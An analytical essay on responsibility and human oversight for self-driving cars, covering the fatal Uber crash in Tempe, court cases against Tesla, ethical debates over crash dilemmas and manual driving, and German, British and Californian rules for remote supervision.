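At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's modified Volvo was approaching at about 44 miles per hour with safety monitor Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

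| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Predicted no conflict |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Predicted no conflict |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Predicted no conflict |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Predicted no conflict |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Predicted no conflict |
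| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was preparing for a right turn.

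The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its monitors to expect them.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited a second, without alerting the monitor, to check the hazard or let her act. If it was then too late to avoid the collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

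Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. The car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving Herzberg more time to cross. These figures assume that the car braked that hard immediately, which another limit in Uber's software would have prevented.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned both off whenever its own software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

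Vasquez's phone records show that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where investigators concluded she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

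Uber had made such a lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed Vasquez as she worked, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. The company had good reason to check, since in less than a year it had caught 18 other monitors breaking its phone rules and had dismissed nine of them.

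### One conviction

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it asked another county's attorney to decide on charges. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. Polk returned the case to the local prosecutors and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor saying she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone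 while the programme played on her own phone. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone.

Uber faced some consequences. Fortune (2019) reports that it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Arizona's governor had already suspended its permission to test there. But no criminal court examined Uber's decisions to turn off the Volvo's emergency braking, delay its own system's emergency braking and remove the second employee.

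The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. The agency's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign legal fault, and federal law bars victims from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car and had a camera system alert monitors who looked away from the road. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, its software from that September began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Vasquez could not have made any of these changes, though she could have put her phone away. Convicting her may make other monitors more careful, but it gives a company little reason to improve its automatic braking.

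### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish finds this pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes, even though the machines had given them confusing information.

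Vasquez is an imperfect example, because she had time to act and was not watching the road. Suppose instead that an attentive monitor had been in the same car and the pedestrian had stepped out 1.2 seconds before impact. The monitor could hardly have begun to brake. The company could still truthfully say that the monitor's job was to intervene in emergencies and that the monitor failed to do so.

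Remote agents may also end up in this position. If an agent wrongly tells a car that a school bus is not loading, as happened in Austin, the company's log shows who gave the answer and when. Retraining that agent makes sense if they were careless, but does little good if the picture was too dark to read or the company allowed too little time to answer. In those cases, the log makes the wrong person look responsible.

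### How observers divide the blame

Ordinary people also tend to put more of the blame on the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver drove the car and a second could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

In some cases the first driver was doing the right thing until the second overrode it and caused the crash. Participants then mostly blamed the second driver, whether it was human or machine. In other cases the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. When a person and a machine had both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash was a case of this second kind. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient on faulty software if they set the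 standards for shared control, and suggest that national rules may be necessary.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) tested whether people make allowances for the way automation slows a driver's response. Participants recognised that the driver had been less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer. The paper recommends making the public more aware of the problem. That may not help much, because the participants already recognised the driver's disadvantage and blamed the driver anyway.

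In both studies, people judged hypothetical crashes without hearing evidence from either side. A jury hears from lawyers and experts, and may look more closely at what the company did.

### A jury that blamed both

In April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

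Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The verdict is good evidence that a human driver, even one as plainly careless as McGee, doesn't always shield the company.

But blaming the driver reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation figures appear to be only Tesla's share. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's analysis, *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), puts the award to Benavides's parents at $59 million, and 33% of that is $19.5 million.

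The jury valued the couple's losses at about $129 million, and the driver's 67% share was about $86 million. Few private drivers could pay that much. If software had been the only driver, Tesla might have owed the whole amount. A robotaxi company would gain less by blaming its human monitor, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence.

The verdict may be overturned. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, but Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. If the court accepts this argument, a driver's carelessness could protect a company from punitive damages as well as reduce the compensation it owes.

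Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla, opposing any duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

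In another Florida case, punitive damages depended on what the plaintiff could prove about Tesla. In February 2025, a state appeals court barred them over a 2019 crash that killed the driver of a Model 3. *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025) reports that the driver's widow had failed to prove that Tesla probably knew its self-driving feature would cause death or serious injury.

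### Meaningful human control

If the presence of a person is not enough, one needs some way to tell whether anyone is really in control. The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate about automated weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
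- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person in the car. A driverless car could meet both, and a car with a monitor could fail both.

Tracking human reasons is harder than obeying orders or traffic rules, because those reasons conflict. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about an automated car behind a slow cyclist. The passenger will reach an important meeting on time if the car keeps its speed, and the opposite lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rules. The passenger, the cyclist and the legislators who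 wrote the rules all have reasons that matter, so an engineer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

A monitor in the driver's seat can meet the tracking condition if the car responds to their commands in time. Uber's car gave up control as soon as Vasquez turned the wheel. But the software's one-second delay gave more weight to the company's wish to avoid false alarms than to the much stronger reason not to hit someone. Under the tracing condition, responsibility falls partly on Vasquez, who had been through Uber's training on the system's limits and knew what her job was. It also falls on the managers who removed her colleague and the engineers who delayed the braking.

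Both conditions are harder to meet for a remote agent. The car in Austin followed the agent's answer, but the agent presumably also had a reason to protect the children, and waiting would have protected them better. The answer is easy to trace to the agent, but holding the agent responsible is fair only if they could see the scene clearly and understood what the car would do next. An agent who helps one car for a few seconds and then moves on to another city may not know the street or the outcome.

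Engineers usually understand the system best, and they can build reasons into it long before a crash. But they may weigh those reasons badly, as Waymo's engineers did when cars designed not to hold up buses drove past stopped school buses. Hundreds of people may work on such software, so the company has to record who assessed the risk and who approved the release. Without that record, the decision can be traced only to a department, and no individual has to answer for it.

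### Can anyone measure it?

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure how much control drivers have and how much they feel they have. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept to 50 kilometres per hour and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial it also steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

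The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time. In traded control, the automation gave way completely when the driver applied enough force, then gradually took over again after the driver let go. Each person tried each method four times. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car, among other things.

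Drivers reacted faster under shared control and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcycle, which supports the idea that people respond better when they are still doing some of the steering. But the researchers confirmed only one of the 15 links they had predicted between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

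Also contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control, after adjusting for the type of control and other behaviour. A regulator who relied on drivers' ratings might therefore approve a system that felt reassuring but left people slow to respond. The car's apparent understanding was an illusion, because its automation followed a fixed path and could not adapt to anyone.

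George and colleagues call their results preliminary. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university community, and the researchers had warned them that the automation might cause collisions. Drivers on an ordinary trip would probably be less prepared. The study covered only the driver, so it could not test whether engineers or managers also bear responsibility.

These difficulties support the objection that meaningful human control is too vague to use as a regulatory standard. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should prevail when they conflict, and the tracing condition does not specify how well a person must understand a system with millions of learned settings. A company could claim to meet both conditions by giving an employee a training course and putting them in the car.

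Laws use other loose standards, such as "reasonable care", but courts have had many cases to work out what that means for drivers. They have no such history with meaningful human control, which is more useful as a source of narrower rules that an inspector can check. A rule could require a company that names someone as an overseer to show what that person can see, how many seconds they have to act and which of their commands the car will carry out. Uber's system would have failed such a test because it first alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact.

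## Is it wrong in principle to let a machine take decisions that can kill?

It is not wrong in principle to let a car make decisions that can kill, provided that people can examine and change the policy behind those decisions, and that the policy does not protect some road users by sacrificing others. If driverless cars killed half as many people as human drivers do, someone could still object that a machine has no business deciding whom to put at risk. The same person might oppose letting software pass death sentences, even if it made fewer errors than judges.

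### Acting for moral reasons

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises one form of this objection, which the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made against autonomous weapons in 2015. They argue that even if a weapon's moral decisions were as good as a person's, using it in war would be wrong because it cannot act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, who may obey the laws of war but is unmoved by any moral reason to do so. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if those soldiers never shot a civilian.

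A self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian because that path has the lowest penalty, not because it cares whether she lives. Nyholm and Smids's *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) quotes Purves and colleagues, who expected that driverless cars "would likely be required to make life and death decisions".

But the objection is much weaker for cars than for weapons. An army uses a weapon to kill the people it selects, while a robotaxi company wants its cars to arrive without hitting anyone, so nearly every death they cause is a failure. We also don't demand good motives from human drivers. A driver who stops at a crossing only for fear of losing their licence keeps the pedestrian just as safe as one who cares about her.

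People can also supply the moral reasons in advance. An engineer may program a car to slow down near schools because children's lives matter, and the car then carries out that decision without understanding it. Nyholm and Smids argue that the most important moral decisions are the ones people make at this planning stage.

Purves and colleagues think the fact that a machine doesn't act for moral reasons counts strongly against letting it make life-or-death decisions, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this. Simpson rejects their argument even for weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from civilians, as soldiers do, and respond appropriately to blame. Purves and colleagues could reply that such a robot might do both without caring about anyone it spared.

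### Treating people as quantities

Software that plans a car's path has to weigh the risk of hitting someone against everything else, including delay. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) reproduces an example from a Google patent, in which a car stuck behind a large truck considers changing lanes to get a better view of the traffic lights. The penalty for each bad outcome is its severity multiplied by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so the penalty is 1. Losing information from a camera has a severity of 10 and a probability of 10%, which gives the same penalty. The numbers are only illustrations, but any planner of this kind has to put a person's life and a camera view on the same scale.

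Letting a machine take decisions that can kill offends anyone who believes that human dignity must never be traded for other goods. Germany's constitutional court applied a similar principle in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. It held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments.

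But imposing a small risk on someone is different from sacrificing them. A person who drives to the shops for milk accepts a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, but this doesn't mean they value the milk more than the pedestrian's life. Goodall makes a similar point about the $9.4 million that US transport officials used as the value of preventing one death. The figure helped them choose between safety improvements, but it did not allow anyone to kill a person by paying that amount. Goodall suggests that a car should give much more weight to a life as death becomes more likely. One certain death would then count for more than a thousand separate one-in-a-thousand chances of death.

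Even so, minimising total harm can be unfair. If a car programmed to do this had to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of them wearing a helmet, it would always hit the one with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Goodall concludes that engineers may have to keep some information out of the calculation.

### Germany's ethical rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to develop ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published twenty rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The rules were recommendations, but German lawmakers later drew on them.

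The commission would permit automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human driving. Any risks that engineers could not remove would then be no reason to forbid it. The state would have to license and monitor the systems, and engineers would have to prevent dangerous situations, for example by making cars drive defensively or restricting them to roads they can handle.

Under the commission's rule, a car that cannot avoid causing harm must damage property or injure an animal rather than injure a person. The commission acknowledged that this could go badly wrong if the property were a road tanker full of oil. It kept the rule because engineers could program it and it would prevent harm in most cases.

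The rules strictly forbid a car from choosing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting one victim against another, and they forbid people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who have no part in it.

The commission concluded that no program could be ethically beyond question in a true dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. Courts judge blame afterwards, from the details of the emergency, and the commission did not think programmers could turn such judgements into general rules beforehand.

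It did accept that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. If a braking rule cut each resident's yearly risk of dying on the road from 4 to 2 in 100,000, even a resident who later died because of the rule would have had good reason to want it.

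Reducing the number of injuries is hard to reconcile with a ban on weighing victims against one another. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it cannot save them all. But it did not conclude that a human must always decide, and its rules require a car to reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency.

### Crash dilemmas

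Nyholm and Smids describe a driverless car carrying five passengers, with a heavy truck heading straight for it. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Under the German rules, the car must ignore the pedestrian's age, and it should not swerve, because the pedestrian had no part in creating the danger.

Cases like this resemble the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people onto one. An online survey called the Moral Machine asked people whom a driverless car should save in similar situations. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, it collected 40 million responses in ten languages from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to save the larger group, but age, gender and social status also influenced their choices.

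The Moral Machine did not let respondents say the car should treat everyone equally. When a study with fewer than 1,000 participants added that option, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. A recent book on these dilemmas reports that 81.6% of participants still wanted to save the larger group. Hölzer checked the study's data and found that the book seems to have reversed the figures, and that 81.6% had chosen equal treatment. If Hölzer is right, even the preference for saving more lives depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

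Nyholm and Smids think the trolley problem is a poor guide to programming cars. The bystander in the problem decides alone and in an instant, while many people plan a car's behaviour in advance and can take far more into account. The bystander also knows who will die, but a car can only estimate the probabilities. Philosophers who discuss the trolley problem usually set aside legal and moral responsibility, which carmakers and legislators cannot do.

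A real car could rarely make the choices posed in the Moral Machine experiment. Hölzer points out that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, and cannot always count the people in front of them.

Swerving also uses grip that the tyres need for braking. If the tyres can provide a total acceleration of 7 metres per second squared and the car uses 5.6 of that to steer, it has only 4.2 left for braking, because the two act at right angles (5.6² + 4.2² = 7²). Over 10 metres, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour slows to about 14 if it brakes in a straight line, but only to about 22 if it also swerves this hard.

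*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) argues that, because of tyre grip and the car's limited information, braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice in a trolley problem. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way law and morality distribute responsibility, and would let a car swerve only if this put nobody else at risk. Under this rule, a car will sometimes fail to save the larger group, but nobody has to rank the victims.

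### A cyclist and a lorry

Cars distribute risk on ordinary trips too. A driverless car might overtake a cyclist on its right as a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. If the car gives the cyclist more room, it passes closer to the lorry. The table gives invented figures for a billion such passes.

| Gap left for the cyclist | Cyclists injured | Car passengers injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
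| 1.0 metre | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 1.3 metres | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 1.5 metres | 20 | 50 | 70 |

A company that cared only about its paying passengers would choose 1 metre, and one that wanted the fewest injuries would choose 1.3. A company would choose 1.5 only if it counted an injured cyclist as more than 2.5 injured passengers, perhaps because cyclists have no protection and gain nothing from the car's journey. The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry had passed, which would protect everyone but delay the traffic behind. Human drivers make the same choice every day, mostly without thinking.

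Goodall takes a similar case from another patent, in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car to reduce the total danger. Over millions of miles, this would slightly reduce crashes for truck drivers and slightly increase them for drivers of small cars, who were never asked to accept the extra risk.

Lack of consent is a serious moral objection, but it also applies to human driving, since pedestrians never agreed to share the street with drunk or distracted drivers. The objection is strongest when automation shifts risk onto particular people. If car occupant deaths fell from 60 to 20 while pedestrian deaths rose from 40 to 50, the total would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians would still have a legitimate complaint. Hölzer warns that a lower crash total could hide such a shift, and that sensors have more trouble detecting children because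 children are small.

A programming policy that shifted risk onto some road users would fail the German commission's test of lowering everyone's risk equally. Waymo's record so far shows no such shift onto pedestrians or cyclists as groups, since its injury crashes involving each group are well below the human benchmark.

### A driver's reflex and a company's policy

When a child runs into the road, a human driver usually brakes or swerves by reflex, with no time to weigh moral reasons. An objection to decisions made without moral reasons therefore also applies to many that humans make in emergencies. Goodall notes that a driverless car relies on software, which engineers may have written years earlier, instead of instinct. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, points out that people can therefore decide in advance who should bear a risk, rather than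 only judge a driver's decision afterwards.

The German commission was uneasy about programming life-and-death choices in advance. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and could save them by driving over the cliff. If a programmer had already made that choice, the driver would no longer have moral control over their own life or death. The programmer would also have to work from an abstract description, without a driver's intuitive grasp of the scene.

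This is a good reason not to program a private car to sacrifice its owner, although the driver's freedom in this example includes the freedom to hit the children. The argument is much less persuasive for a robotaxi, because bus and taxi passengers already leave such decisions to someone else.

People can debate a policy only if someone can state it. Goodall prefers explicit risk calculations to machine learning partly because investigators can trace them after a crash. A neural network may follow a policy that nobody wrote down, but a company can still measure how much room its cars leave for cyclists, publish the result and retrain the software if the public thinks the gap is too small. If a company keeps its policy secret, the public has no more say in it than in a driver's reflexes. The German commission wanted the guidance for programming cars made public and reviewed by an independent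 body.

### When human driving needs a justification

Sparrow and Howard argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. Once the cars put other people at less risk, they say, a human driver would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", so driving by hand would become unethical and should eventually be illegal.

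Sparrow and Howard think lawsuits could start this change. Someone injured by a human driver might argue that the driver was negligent to take the wheel of a car that could have driven itself more safely. Victims might also sue carmakers for offering manual control. Since people keep their cars for years, Sparrow and Howard expect governments to begin by requiring automation in new cars.

Sparrow and Howard acknowledge a problem with comparing software to the average driver. A small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most. A careful driver who switched to it would take on extra risk for other people's benefit. They reply that software will soon overtake even the best drivers, and that governments should in any case judge public health policy by its total effect.

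Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, also compare ordinary driving with drunk driving, but only under four conditions:

1. Autonomous cars are as easy to obtain as ordinary ones.
2. They cost about the same.
3. They serve people's travel needs as well and as reliably.
4. They put other people at less risk of death and injury.

Bhargava and Berkey argue that if two equally good ways to travel cost about the same, it is wrong to choose the one that is significantly more dangerous to others. They would count even a 5% or 10% difference as significant. They would also let the state ban the sale of new human-driven cars, for much the same reasons that people give for compulsory vaccination.

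Waymo's record makes it plausible that the fourth condition is met on the streets it serves, at least if the alternative is an average driver rather than a careful one. The other conditions are far from being met. Waymo sells rides, not cars, and Bhargava and Berkey are writing about Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere.

The main reply appeals to liberty. *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive* starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which it takes to mean that the state may forbid an activity only if it violates someone else's rights. It accepts that human driving may add unnecessary risk, but argues that running on the pavement instead of a treadmill does too, and that nobody has a right to be free of every small risk.

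If a trip poses 10 units of risk to others with a human driver and 2 with an automated one, choosing to drive manually adds 8 units. Going for a drive for fun instead of staying at home adds all 10. The paper argues that if the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, neither does driving manually to work.

This argument is persuasive about a single trip, but laws apply to millions of trips. At the recent US rate of road deaths, a 10-mile drive has about a 1 in 8 million chance of killing someone, including the driver. If 100 million people each take one, about 13 people will die. Most drunk drivers also get home without hurting anyone, but drunk driving is still illegal. The paper replies that drunk driving adds a much larger risk, so the disagreement is partly about how much extra risk justifies a ban.

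Müller and Gogoll (2020) argue in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* that the risks of traffic are not negligible and that people accept them only if they get something in return. They would ban manual driving from regular traffic if automated cars become significantly safer, but they also look for a way to accommodate people who love to drive.

The German commission held that a general gain in safety could not by itself justify forcing people to use automated cars, because freedom includes the choice not to use a technology. The Technical University of Munich's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* reports that Christoph Lütge, one of the commission's members, also opposes forcing anyone to give up control of their car. The argument from freedom is strong when drivers endanger only themselves, but they also endanger pedestrians, who get none of the pleasure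 of driving.

Automatic emergency braking is a compromise, since it leaves the driving to a person. If it made human-driven cars nearly as safe for other people as driverless ones, Bhargava and Berkey's argument would no longer support a ban on human driving.

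## Where does the law now require a person?

A car can legally carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in California, Texas, Germany and some Chinese cities. Most of these places still require a person to be involved, but that person seldom has to approve what the car does. "Human oversight" can mean authorising a manoeuvre or answering the phone when a fire crew calls. The rules are easiest to compare by who the person is, where they must be, and what they must be able to make the car do.

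### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles since 28 July 2021. According to Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a law firm's guide, such a vehicle no longer needs a driver, but a person must be able to intervene in an emergency. The Road Traffic Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry), calls this person the technical supervisor. The vehicle may run only in a defined area of public road approved by the authorities. The supervisor can look after several vehicles from a distant control room without having to watch any of them continuously.

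Suppose a driverless shuttle in Hamburg comes up behind a broken-down van, and the only way past is across a solid white line. The Act prescribes what happens next:

1. The shuttle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it puts itself in a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes a way past to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge the proposal.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if it would not endanger traffic.
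4. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself. If a supervisor orders something that would endanger people, the shuttle must refuse and stay in the minimal risk condition.

The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving at any time. Switching it off sends the vehicle into the minimal risk condition, which the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) defines as a standstill at the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. While the bill was before parliament, a Bundestag committee gave passengers the same power. Once the vehicle has stopped this way, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately.

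Of the regimes compared here, Germany's comes closest to requiring human approval, and it resembles the way Motional's cars already request help. But the supervisor approves only manoeuvres that the vehicle cannot make under the ordinary rules, so a lane change or a turn across traffic needs no approval. The procedure also depends on the vehicle detecting a problem, so a shuttle that failed to recognise a closed lane would drive into it without proposing a manoeuvre to the supervisor.

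The German procedure also would not have prevented a Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian in 2023, because the Act lets a vehicle enter the minimal risk condition on its own. The Cruise car was trying to do that when it pulled over.

*Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (Kleemann and Arzt, 2021) finds that the Act places most duties on the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, rather than on the supervisor. The keeper has to maintain the vehicle and make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. An ordinance adopted in 2022 added detailed duties and required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Such a qualification would help someone diagnose a faulty sensor, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether there is room to pass a van.

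### Remote driving in Germany and Britain

Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving for a five-year trial period. A person outside the vehicle steers it through a control station. The ordinance treats this as driving under the Road Traffic Act, so that person is legally a driver and has a driver's duties.

German law therefore treats a person who steers the shuttle across the white line as its driver, but not a supervisor who approves the crossing. This is close to SAE International's distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. It is open to the objection Koopman raises with the example of the remote "go" button, since in both cases the vehicle crosses the line because a person decided that it should.

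In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that the British government ban remote driving from beyond the line of sight with nobody in the vehicle, unless the company had first obtained permission by showing that its system was safe. It also recommended a ban on remote driving from abroad, since British police could do little about a dangerous driver in another country. Remote drivers would be responsible for driving badly, but not for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection. The Automated Vehicles Act requires a licensed operator to oversee journeys in cars that drive themselves with nobody in charge on board.

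### California: a person who can stop the car

California requires a company to test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver on board, and then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. The California DMV announced these rules in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase takes at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, which the state had previously banned from testing.

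Fifty thousand miles, which Waymo's whole fleet covers in about two hours, is not much evidence about crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have one injury crash every 265,000 miles, so a dangerous system could easily pass without hurting anyone. The state therefore also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the use its maker intends.

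California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that removes the driver to keep a communication link to the car, continuously monitor the link and the car's status, and explain what the car will do if the link fails. These requirements do not include having a person watch the road.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets separate conditions for remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver needs a state permit and three years with a valid licence, and must not have caused an injury crash in that time or driven drunk in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid licence and the company's certification for each type of request. The rules are stricter for remote drivers, but Waymo and most of its competitors say they do not use remote driving in ordinary service. The advice their cars receive every day falls under the rules for assistants.

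Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise the car and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. So even a company that describes its remote staff as advisers has to give them a command that stops the car. This command is cruder than the German one, because it may leave the car in a traffic lane. The rules do not require a person to approve a manoeuvre before the car makes it.

The staff can work abroad. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the department accepts foreign driving licences, which allows Waymo to keep using agents in the Philippines. The committee also found that working hours are limited for remote truck drivers but not for people who remotely drive robotaxis. A Californian taxi driver, by contrast, must take a six-hour break after 12 hours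 of driving.

### What police and firefighters can demand

AB 1777, the state law behind the 30-second limit for answering emergency hotlines, gives officials the right to reach a person who has power over the car. Under the statute, as reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a firefighter beside a car must be able to talk to a remote operator just as quickly through a device on the vehicle.

The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The last two options matter most when the car is blocking a fire engine. If the car has manual controls usable at the scene, police and firefighters must have access to them in an emergency. Heavy trucks are exempt from the rules on voice devices and manual controls, but their makers must still staff the telephone line.

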